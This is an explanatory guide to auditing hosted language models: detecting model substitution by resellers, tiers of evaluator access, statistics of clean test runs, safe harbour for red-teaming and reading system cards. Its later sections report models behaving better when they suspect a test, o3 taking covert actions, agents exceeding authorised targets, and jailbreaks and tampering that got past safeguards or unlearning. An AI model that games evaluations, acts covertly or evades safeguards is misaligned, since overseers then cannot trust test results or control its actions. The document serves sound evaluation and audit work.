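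Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, looked for giveaways of this kind by asking models for random digits and strings, because each model's choices are biased in its own way. For the typical pair of commercial models, about 8 queries were enough when 40% of requests were swapped and about 64 when 5% were, so the count grew as 1/q, where q is the share of requests swapped. This advantage disappears for closely related models, because a single answer rarely reveals which one produced it. It also disappears in the practical version of the audit, whose query count grows as 1/q². To guard against false alarms, that version uses an estimate, fixed in advance, of how often the genuine model gives answers that look like giveaways. With 80 queries and 30% of requests swapped, it had an average power of 85% across the 218 of 272 pairs that were distinct enough to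 audit, and a false-alarm rate of 1.7%.

### Comparing whole answers

Most uses of a model involve longer text than a "yes" or a digit. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared passages with a statistic called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. It needs only black-box access, plus a supply of answers from the genuine model. Their test works like this:

1. Send the same 25 prompts to the genuine model and to the service, and collect about ten answers per prompt from each.
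2. Measure the similarity k of two answers to the same prompt by lining them up and counting the positions where they have the same character or token. (A token is a word or part of a word.)
3. Compute MMD = average k within the genuine answers + average k within the service's answers − 2 × average k between the two groups. If both groups come from the same model, the result should be close to zero.
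4. Find out how large the result gets by chance, either by comparing the genuine model with itself many times or by repeatedly shuffling the two groups together and splitting them again.
5. Flag the service if its result is larger than all but 5% of the chance results.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions of a model. It nearly always detected a swap to an unrelated model, and it detected swaps between closely related Llama models about three-quarters of the time.

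Cai and colleagues got weaker results. They mixed answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with answers from its 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied only 20% of the answers, the test flagged the service about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest one. For smaller models, the test's power stayed below 20% even when the 8-bit version supplied every answer. Cai and colleagues used the shuffling method, which Gao and colleagues warn can reduce power, and this may explain part of the difference.

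*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit designed to be harder for a host to notice. The auditor takes prompts from real conversations and sends each one to the service only once. The auditor also runs the genuine model locally and collects 100 answers to each prompt. For every token in an answer, the genuine model ranks all the tokens that could have come next. The answer's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so an answer made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores zero.

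The auditor then finds where the service's answer falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its percentile is 0.83. When the models are the same, the percentiles from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from that:

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest of n percentiles, and (2i − 1)/(2n) is where it would fall if the percentiles were evenly spread. A large ω² means the service's answers are too predictable, too surprising or too bunched to come from the genuine model.

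Averaged over swap rates from 0% to 100%, the rank test's power to detect 4-bit versions of three small models was between 0.39 and 0.64, compared with 0.21 to 0.63 for MMD. Both tests mostly failed to detect 8-bit versions, with average power of 0.16 or less. The rank test did better on a harmless difference. MMD flagged a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service every time, which Zhu and colleagues traced to a missing space at the start of each answer. When they restored the space, MMD flagged the model 21% of the time.

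### Allowing for honest differences

That missing space is a small example of how hard it is to tell substitution from ordinary differences in how hosts run a model. Honest hosts run the same model at different temperatures (a setting for how randomly it picks words), cut off unlikely words, penalise repetition or add their own standing instructions. Each of these choices changes the text and hosts seldom document them, so an auditor who treats every difference as substitution will accuse honest companies.

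In *API-TAIL* (2026), researchers at the company TokenRhythm Technologies recalibrated versions of the MMD and rank tests so that neither would often flag any of a range of legitimate settings. When a tenth of 200 requests were swapped to another model, both recalibrated tests had zero power to detect it.

Their own method uses the fact that changing a setting such as temperature affects the whole batch of answers, while partial substitution leaves a few strange ones. The auditor measures how surprising each answer would be coming from the genuine model, then finds the temperature at which the batch looks normal. Any answer that is still more than three standard deviations too surprising counts as suspicious, and the auditor flags the service if it has more of these answers than legitimate settings produce. With 200 requests, a tenth of them answered by a substitute model, the method caught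 the main substitutes between 33% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the length of the answers. None of the 26 hosts treated as honest had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%, but the researchers judged them honest from their documentation and a short probe, so a host that cheats carefully could be among them.

The method also had a serious weakness against a realistic form of cheating, selling an older model as the current one. When the substitute was the previous release of Alibaba's Qwen model, served from the developer's own platform, and the auditor sent requests as an ordinary user would, the method detected none of the one-tenth swaps and 7% of the one-quarter swaps.

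### Word probabilities and attested hardware

With grey-box access, an auditor who has the genuine weights can run the same text locally and compare the word probabilities with those the service returns. Cai and colleagues consider this the strongest software method, because even slight changes to the weights alter the probabilities. But they support it with example comparisons, which don't establish an error rate. The probabilities also vary slightly with the chips and software, so the auditor has to decide how much variation to accept. Cai and colleagues also compared the answers themselves. Even with models set to choose the most likely word every time, the answers from commercial services never exactly matched the local ones across 100 prompts.

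A host can prevent the comparison by not returning the probabilities. In March 2025, Anthropic, Mistral and Amazon's Bedrock returned none, and OpenAI returned them for the 20 most likely words. A host determined to cheat could also return genuine probabilities whenever a request looks like an audit.

Hardware attestation checks the model without statistics. The chip signs a record of the software and weights it has loaded, and the customer checks that record against a published fingerprint of the genuine model. If every answer is tied to the attested machine, swapping the model for one request in a thousand is as detectable as swapping it for all of them. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on an Nvidia H100 chip with these protections on. With 64 simultaneous requests, total output fell by about 3% and the wait for the first word rose by 16%. That overhead is small enough for many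 uses, but the host has to agree to attestation, someone has to publish a fingerprint that customers trust, and everyone has to trust the chipmaker.

### Who can supply the genuine model

An auditor can build a reference for an open-weight model from the downloaded weights, but only the developer can supply one for a closed model. The rank test, *API-TAIL* and the comparison of word probabilities all require running the genuine model locally, so an outsider can't use them on Claude or GPT.

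An outsider can compare a reseller's model with the developer's official API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model. *KBF* (2026) describes such an audit, which uses questions at the edge of what a model knows. The audit caught all 155 substitutions the researchers tried, across 16 commercial models, and rejected none of the 16 controls that served the named model. Zero false alarms in 16 controls is encouraging, but a true false-alarm rate as high as 17% could still produce that result. The larger limitation is that the audit assumes the official API serves the named model. If the developer quietly served a cheaper version there, the reference would change too, and the comparison would not detect the switch.

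*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a check that uses the short summaries of reasoning some services show beside their answers. Before the service opens, a trusted auditor gets access to each model and uses a secret key to assign it about 30% of the vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model slightly favour those words in its summaries. Later, the auditor needs only a summary and the key to count the favoured words and check whether they fit the model named.

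With false alarms held at 1%, this caught between 97.5% and 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject, and 87.4% for the hardest pair of models. The main tests all used open-weight models with at most 7 billion parameters, far smaller than companies' flagship models. Translating the summaries into another language and back cut detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute trained to imitate genuine summaries passed as the real model 63% of the time.

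A host could also have the genuine model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their check covers only the summary. Still, the method would let a regulator check a closed model without seeing the company's logs, if the company agreed to the setup.

### How often it happens

Nobody has measured substitution across the whole market. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 offerings of Llama models from nine companies, for less than a dollar per test, and flagged 11 because their output differed from the original model's. The flagged offerings included all of Perplexity's, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 did. All of Together AI's offerings passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, which the paper discloses. A flag doesn't prove substitution, because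 quantisation or a faulty setting could also explain the difference. In a later audit by Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 14 of 15 pairs of hosts offering the same open-weight model were distinguishable, so differences between hosts are normal.

"Shadow APIs" are unofficial resellers that people use to avoid high prices or regional bans. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 offerings from three of these services with LLMmap, a program that identifies a model from its answers to set questions, and 11 (45.8%) matched a different model from the one advertised. LLMmap raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions on six offerings the researchers had set up themselves. The MMD test raised false alarms 4.7% of the time and missed 18.7% of substitutions on the same six.

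At a 3% false-alarm rate, chance would explain about one of the 11 mismatches. Some of the others are still doubtful as evidence of cheating. In two cases, the model served matched a larger and more expensive one than the customer had ordered, which would not save the service money. Two services' "GPT-5" matched a Chinese model with only 9 billion parameters, yet scored within 8 percentage points of the real GPT-5 on competition mathematics, which a model that small would be unlikely to do. The case against one service's DeepSeek-Reasoner is much stronger, because the model matched DeepSeek's cheaper non-reasoning model and scored 39 points too low in mathematics.

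A model can pass the identity check and still perform worse than advertised. On all three services, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed the check, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 84% through Google's own API. The researchers suspect that the resellers had disabled or reduced its reasoning. Buyers should therefore test both the model's identity and its performance on the task they need it for.

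In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) audited ten ordinary commercial resellers and found models substituted without notice, lost conversation history, and bills that didn't match the published prices.

### Keeping the result valid

A correct identification holds only for the day of the test, because a service's behaviour can change over time (drift). A buyer can limit drift by pinning the version, which means requesting a dated release such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07` instead of plain "GPT-5". Pinning depends on the developer keeping its promise not to change that release, and it doesn't stop a host from quantising the model, so the contract should also require notice of changes to the hosting. A buyer has full control over the version only when running a saved copy of an open-weight model on its own machines.

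If the model is closed, the buyer can save a few hundred answers on the day of the evaluation and use them as the reference later. Gao and colleagues propose their test for this purpose. Because it compares the service's later answers with its earlier ones, it can't show that the model was the right one on the day of the evaluation.

Some services return a "system fingerprint", a code that typically changes when the underlying model does. Lin and colleagues treat a new code mid-conversation as a sign that the model has been switched, though a dishonest reseller could forge the code. The shadow API audit recommends that researchers record the address, version and date of every test, keep the raw answers, and repeat a few identity checks daily or every few thousand requests.

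Daily checks need a strict significance threshold. At the usual 5% level, an unchanged service would set off about 18 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them. At 0.1%, it would set off roughly one every three years, but the buyer would need more queries to catch the same change. An alarm that persists on a second, larger sample is a good reason to repeat the original evaluation before relying on its scores again.

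## Establishing what access you have and what it can show

Once an assessor has confirmed which model is answering, how much its answers can prove depends on the assessor's access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into model access (what an evaluator can do with the model), model information (what the developer reveals about it) and time. The paper is about outside specialists who test a model before its release for abilities such as planning a cyberattack, but the same division is just as useful to a hospital choosing a chatbot.

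More of one kind of access only partly makes up for a lack of another. Access to the model's word probabilities helps an evaluator who is short of time, because they can reach a firm result from fewer answers. But an evaluator who had the whole training dataset and no view of the model's internals would still struggle to find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret phrase triggers. An evaluator with only three days could make little use of a complete set of internal test reports.

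Ordinary customers have much less access. They test the released product with its filters on and a limit on how many requests they can send. The filters can hide what the model can do, and the limit may stop a tester from collecting enough answers for a reliable result.

### What each kind of access allows

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) matches kinds of tests to kinds of access. The table builds on that paper's list, with additions from Charnock and colleagues and from *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

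| Access | Tests it allows | What they can establish | What they tend to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black-box | Benchmarks, trials on the buyer's own tasks, manual attacks, automated searches for harmful prompts | Whether the system failed on these inputs, with these settings | Rare failures, backdoors, abilities that filters or training conceal |
| Grey-box | The same, plus direct measurement of an answer's probability and some tests for whether a text was in the training data | More exact failure rates on chosen prompts | Failures on prompts nobody tried, and causes deep inside the model |
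| White-box | Attacks that use the model's internals, further training, study of its internal activity | A cautious estimate of the worst the model could do, and signs of hidden knowledge | Faults in the developer's methods, and harms that arise only in the product |
| Documentary | Review of training data, methods, internal results and incident records | What went into the model, and whether the developer's tests resemble the intended use | Whatever the developer didn't record or disclose, and how the model behaves in practice |

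Black-box access works well for proving that a fault exists, but less well for establishing its cause. Testers who see a hospital's chatbot invent a drug dose once know that it can, even without access to the model's parameters. But when a chatbot refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model, from a filter in front of it or from the deployer's standing instructions, and black-box tests can't reliably distinguish between these. The source matters because a company can change a filter overnight.

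Grey-box access mainly adds precision. Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance of starting a forbidden answer to a certain prompt. An evaluator who sends that prompt 300 times has a 55% chance of seeing no failure. An evaluator who can see the word probabilities can read the 0.2% from a single request. This works only when the first few words show that the answer is forbidden, and only for prompts the evaluator thought of.

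Word probabilities also allow membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training data by measuring how high a probability the model assigns to its words. Mestre could have tried this on his drafts if Anthropic's service had returned word probabilities. The result would have been a hint at best, because a model can also assign high probabilities to text that wasn't in its training data.

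With white-box access, evaluators can use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output, to calculate which wording makes a harmful answer more likely instead of guessing. They can also train the model further to see whether an ability it seems to lack comes back. Casper and colleagues count further training as white-box access, but Charnock and colleagues count it as grey-box when the evaluator only supplies the data and the developer's service does the training. An evaluation report that uses only the term "grey-box" is therefore ambiguous, and a careful reader will look for a list of what the evaluators could do.

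Documentary access alone doesn't let an evaluator query the system, but it improves the other tests by showing where to focus them. If the records show that the developer tested its safeguards only in English, a hospital in Warsaw can start by testing them in Polish.

### Access levels and the EU Code

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories have to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. The Code doesn't specify what an evaluator should receive in each case, so Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels.

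| | AL1 | AL2 (adds to AL1) | AL3 (adds to AL2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model access | Black-box, with versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, the model's raw reasoning, and filters the evaluator can switch off | Grey-box: further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, word probabilities, the filters' verdicts | White-box: all internal activity and gradients, a free choice of training objective, direct access to the filters |
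| Training data | Topics and sources left out, hazardous topics left in, subjects covered in later training | Nothing more | Detailed breakdown of the contents and of how the developer chose them |
| Product | Standing instructions, tools and permissions | Connections to data and tools, settings used when answering | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Statements about the results, including any that conflict | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
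| Safeguards | List of safeguards, design and performance of the filters | Nothing more | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or a release that depends on the result |
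| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |

The match with the Code is the researchers' own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They worked from public information, so private arrangements may go further than they knew.

AL1 is a demanding standard. Few customers will get a version of the model without refusal training, or a description of how the filters work. Even specialists have had less time than AL1 requires. In 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that went wrong. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may keep changing the model, and the evaluators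 may end up with results for a version that nobody releases.

As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. The closest case may be one recorded in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025), in which Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, of the non-profit Redwood Research, employee-level access. However, employees of an AI company don't necessarily have access to its models' parameters.

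A buyer can use the table as a checklist when a seller calls a model "independently tested". A much more useful description would be "black-box tests of the public product over five days, with the standing instructions but no internal results".

### What 300 clean tests prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and that each test is independent of the others. The chance of running n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that the tests don't rule out, at 95% confidence, is the one that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

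(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 300 tests, p is 0.99%, which means a system that failed 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about once in twenty attempts.

| Tests, all without a failure | Highest failure rate not ruled out | Failures this would mean in a million uses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | about 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
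| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The table gives only the highest failure rate that the tests don't rule out, so the real rate could be far lower, or zero. A single failure in the 300 tests would raise that limit to about 1.6%. Whether 1% is tolerable depends on the kind of failure. At that rate, awkward sentences in draft emails would be a nuisance, but wrong medication doses would disqualify the system.

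Test results are a good guide to real use only if the test questions resemble what users ask. Three hundred tidy questions written by doctors reveal little about how the model will answer patients who write in a second language, leave out symptoms and ask several things at once. Rewording the questions adds little if the model tends to get every version of a question right or every version wrong. Ten versions each of 30 questions are then closer to 30 separate tests than to 300. The best source of test questions is a sample of what real users ask, which a deployer can collect during a pilot with the users' consent.

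Attackers violate the assumption completely, because they look for inputs that fail. Before launching Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many kinds of request. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, over 1,000 hours of testing produced none. But UK AISI made progress towards one in brief initial testing. Within weeks, a jailbreak technique led the US government to impose export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended access. The 1,000 hours were evidence that jailbreaks were hard to find, but an evaluator's skill can matter more than the time spent.

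Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a new filter that blocked that technique "in over 99% of cases". If 1% of attempts still got through, and each were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The filter would still be worth having, since 100 attempts give the company time to notice and close the account.

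### What black-box tests miss

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a language model has far too many possible inputs for anyone to cover, so the result of testing its inputs and outputs depends heavily on which prompts the auditor picks. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it and leave the underlying flaw in place. Google told the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of verifying an AI system than direct access to its source code, and gave input and output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues quoted this claim and called it unsubstantiated.

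This was a strong argument in 2024, but there was less evidence of how much a black-box audit would miss. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, measured this for one kind of fault. They applied eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose its knowledge of a subject, in this case hazardous biology, to Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They had 65 models to attack, including versions saved at different stages and one ready-made model. Five of their attacks changed only the prompt, and six tampered with the model itself by altering its internal activity, removing parameters or training it further.

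The original model correctly answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The most successful unlearning method cut that to 26%, about the score expected from guessing. The best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so a black-box auditor would reasonably have concluded that the knowledge was gone. Tampering raised it to 66%. For every unlearning method that left the model otherwise usable, further training with at most 128 examples recovered more than 30 percentage points.

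The extra training is unlikely to have produced much of the result by teaching the model biology, because the best tampering attack on the original model raised its score only from 70% to 71%.

The better of two further-training attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. UK AISI then supplied a prompt attack that it had kept from most of the team, and further training matched or beat that attack on 60 models. Tampering results also modestly improved predictions of how well the worst prompt attack would do, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

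All 65 models descend from the same small Llama model, so the exact figures may not hold for a flagship model. Tampering can also exaggerate the danger. If a company keeps its model on its own servers and doesn't let customers train it, outsiders can't tamper with it as Che and colleagues did unless they steal the parameters. For such a model, prompt attacks give a minimum for what users could extract, and tampering usually gives a cautious upper estimate. Any user can tamper with an open-weight model, so an evaluation without tampering omits a realistic threat.

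The newer problem is that models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, in which it secretly did something it shouldn't. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when the researchers removed passages of reasoning in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such passages. The experiment required permission to edit the model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access doesn't include.

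Reading a model's written reasoning isn't always enough. In tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the model wrote that it suspected it was being tested 0.8% of the time. Anthropic examined its internal activity and found signs of suspicion it hadn't written down in 6.5% of cases. These signs are indirect and may mean something else, but they suggest that the written reasoning leaves out a good deal.

A larger sample can't solve this. If o3 misbehaves 13% of the time when it suspects a test and 24% of the time when it doesn't, a million tests that it recognises will give a very precise estimate of the 13% rate but no estimate of the 24% rate.

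Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should always assume that a model's awareness of being tested has affected black-box results. Apollo's business is evaluation, so it has an interest in better access, but the figures come from joint work with OpenAI and from Anthropic's own research, and neither company gains by making its models look worse. Still, the conclusion is stronger than the figures support, since ordinary testing did catch o3's covert actions, at roughly half the rate. It seems fair to trust a bad black-box result but to treat a good one as possibly too favorable.

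Apollo Research wants evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, its internal activity, the ability to train it further, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, outside evaluators should get the same tool. A buyer won't get any of this, but can still make tests harder to recognise by running them inside the real product with real documents. After launch, the buyer can also check a sample of answers to see whether the failure rate has changed.

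### Which version the test describes

In November 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. Mowshowitz (2026), who reviewed the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no other difference.

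Like Fable 5, Fable 5.2 passes flagged requests to older models. Security questions usually go to Opus 4.8 and biology questions to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. Customers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. Two people who test "Fable 5.2" on the same security tasks may therefore be testing different setups, one with the fallback and one without.

A test of Fable shows what an ordinary customer gets, which is the result a hospital needs if it wants help with routine letters. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if the safeguards failed needs a test of Mythos, which comes closer to showing what the model can do.

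Anthropic's own benchmark table makes it easy to confuse Fable 5.2 with Mythos 5.2. In the column headed Fable 5.2, the scores for two cybersecurity tests (76.3% and 89.6%) and for protein design (85.1%) belong to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic discloses this in small labels beside the numbers, but a buyer who skims the column will expect Fable to produce results that its safeguards are there to prevent. On a test of scientific work, where Anthropic gives both scores, Fable's 74.6% is very close to Mythos's 75.3%.

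The gap can be larger, even on harmless work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that in the previous release, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cybersecurity safeguards interfered with unrelated tasks. It also points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of that release ran on the fallback model, so someone who tested only the main model would have missed the weak point.

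Safeguards also change while the name stays the same. Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026 and returned on 1 July with its new filter. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by 7 August, Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%. A pharmacist who tried it in June and gave up might have found it useful in August, and a safety test from June would no longer describe it. Pinning a version keeps the model the same, but not necessarily the filters around it. Testers should also record the tier and the fallback settings, and count how often another model answered. They can count this with Fable because Anthropic notifies users when it happens.

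### What companies stand to lose

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from the word probabilities it returned. A version of the model without refusal training would help a criminal, as would an evaluator's notes on getting past the filters. Evaluators who work for several developers may also unintentionally pass one developer's know-how to another.

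Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the dangers into seven categories:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities
- manipulation of the model
- bypassing of its safeguards
- accidental exposure
- stolen login details
- access that stays open after the work is finished

The project, which Google supported, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, some of them from the AI companies. Its severity ratings are informed judgements, not counts of real incidents, so they are better evidence of what could go wrong than of how often it does.

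Giving evaluators access also takes staff time. Staff have to create the accounts, answer the evaluators' questions and supervise anything sensitive, often in the weeks before a launch, when they are busiest. A small developer may have nobody who has done this before.

Most of the remedies come from other industries. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts, restrict their access to what the task requires, log everything they do and require them to sign confidentiality agreements (which may also limit what they can publish). One employee can act as the contact for the whole evaluation, and standard terms save weeks of negotiation. For white-box work, a developer can let evaluators run their analyses through an interface that prevents them from copying the parameters. Secure enclaves could protect both sides' secrets. Tlaie and Farrell prefer evaluations on the developer's premises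 but consider them unfeasible for now. They note that deep access to a company's technology has a precedent, since auditors of the largest online platforms already get source code and relevant data under the EU's Digital Services Act.

Charnock and colleagues believe that leading developers could provide AL2 today without significant security risks. That seems right for most of what AL2 adds, though further training is the hardest part to allow, because an evaluator could use it to remove a model's safeguards. Fear of theft is most convincing as a reason to withhold a model's parameters, and it is hardly a reason to withhold a list of the languages in which the developer tested the model.

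### Permission to test

An outsider with only a customer account may not be allowed to use it for an evaluation. Terms of service commonly forbid trying to produce harmful output or get around safeguards, which is what a safety test involves. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta and Midjourney all prohibited such research. A company could close a researcher's account or sue, and researchers often had no formal way to appeal.

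The companies wrote these rules to stop misuse, which is reasonable because they see only the prompt, and a researcher and a criminal may send the same one. But the rules deter careful researchers more than criminals, who can open another account under a false name.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers commit to a legal and technical safe harbour for research in the public interest, protecting good-faith researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in support in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The group's 2025 policy brief, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, reported that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. Some had suspended researchers who reported flaws.

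At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council explained that legal protections for testing software security don't clearly extend to research on bias, discrimination or toxic output. A researcher who shows that a chatbot leaks passwords may therefore be legally safer than one who shows that it gives worse advice to patients with foreign names.

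The position has improved since then, but unevenly. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in November 2025 and found that their restrictions on researchers varied substantially. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt its *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* (HackerOne, 2026) promise to exempt good-faith research from conflicting terms of service and not to take legal action over it.

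The promise covers only systems the company owns or controls, and only research reported to it while its programme is running. If a bank made the same promise for a chatbot built on another company's model, that company's terms could still apply. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of outside security research. OpenAI selects the members of its testing network, decides what work to commission, and may give some members as little as five to ten hours of work a year. It also runs a separate scheme that lets anyone report security flaws and pays for some of the reports.

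If these restrictions lead researchers to avoid the tests most likely to get their accounts closed, published research will understate the system's failures. A lack of published failures is therefore weaker evidence of trustworthiness for a closed model with strict terms than for an open-weight model that anyone can attack on their own computer.

An assessor who plans anything beyond ordinary use should first get written permission that names the accounts, dates and kinds of test. It is also wise to save every answer outside the account as the work goes on, because a suspension could otherwise cut off access to the evidence.

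## Reading what the company publishes

An assessor who can't test something has to read about it, usually in a document the developer wrote. The main sources are the system card, the training data summary and the benchmark scores in the launch announcement. For each, it helps to ask what it states, what an outsider can check, what is missing and who chose the test.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch page for a model released in September 2026, reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that a player has to work out without instructions. Outsiders can check this score because the ARC Prize foundation, which designed the games, ran the test itself and published the settings. But OpenAI's claim doesn't mention that the score depended heavily on the software Astra was running in.

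The other claim is that Astra went beyond its authorised target in 0% of cases when it faced a difficult or impossible task, compared with 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI built this test, so only someone with OpenAI's tasks could repeat it. A reader also needs the number of attempts, because 50 clean attempts don't rule out a failure rate of 5.8%. OpenAI says the 48% was for Sol "without production safeguards", but it's unclear from the sentence whether Astra also ran without them. If Astra had them, they may explain some of the improvement.

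### System cards

Companies publish capability results more readily than risk results, because high scores sell a model and known risks can be used against the company in court. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined what 13 companies disclosed about their flagship models. Twelve published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat them. Four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch, and three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers couldn't tell how much of a benchmark score came from memorisation.

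Even a long system card can omit basic details. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked up an internal hallucination test in Astra's system card and found that it "doesn't even include the number of test items", according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Without that number, readers can't work out the margin of error. A 4% error rate has a margin of about 4 percentage points either way if it was measured on 100 questions, but less than half a point if it was measured on 10,000.

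Published figures can also change. TNW reports that Emily Forlini of Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page and found that five figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the test run. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI agreed that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested companies should state what changed whenever they revise a score. Until companies do this, a buyer who relies on a figure should save a dated copy of the page.

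Companies publish some documents late or not at all. Google was slow to release a model card for Gemini 2.5, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

### Training-data summaries

EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. A useful summary separates sources by kind: public datasets, pages collected by the company's own web crawler, users' conversations, licensed material, text that people wrote specifically for training, and synthetic data (text that another model generated). For each kind, Wan and colleagues looked for the five largest sources by volume. They also looked for the crawler's name, how website owners can opt out, and how the company tells users that it trains on their conversations.

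Outsiders can check some of what a company publishes about its training data. Website owners can look for the company's crawler in their access logs, and anyone can search a named public dataset for benchmark questions. A phrase like "publicly available data from the internet" is too vague to check.

A summary is much less useful for questions about a single document. If Anthropic's summary didn't list users' conversations as a source, for example, it would only repeat the company's answer to Mestre. Searching the training data could answer such questions, but IBM was the only company in the 2025 index that gave outsiders such as auditors access to its data.

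### How the Transparency Index works

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Wan and colleagues compiled, gives a company one point for each of 100 possible disclosures. Thirty-four cover what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its tests, risks and release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it.

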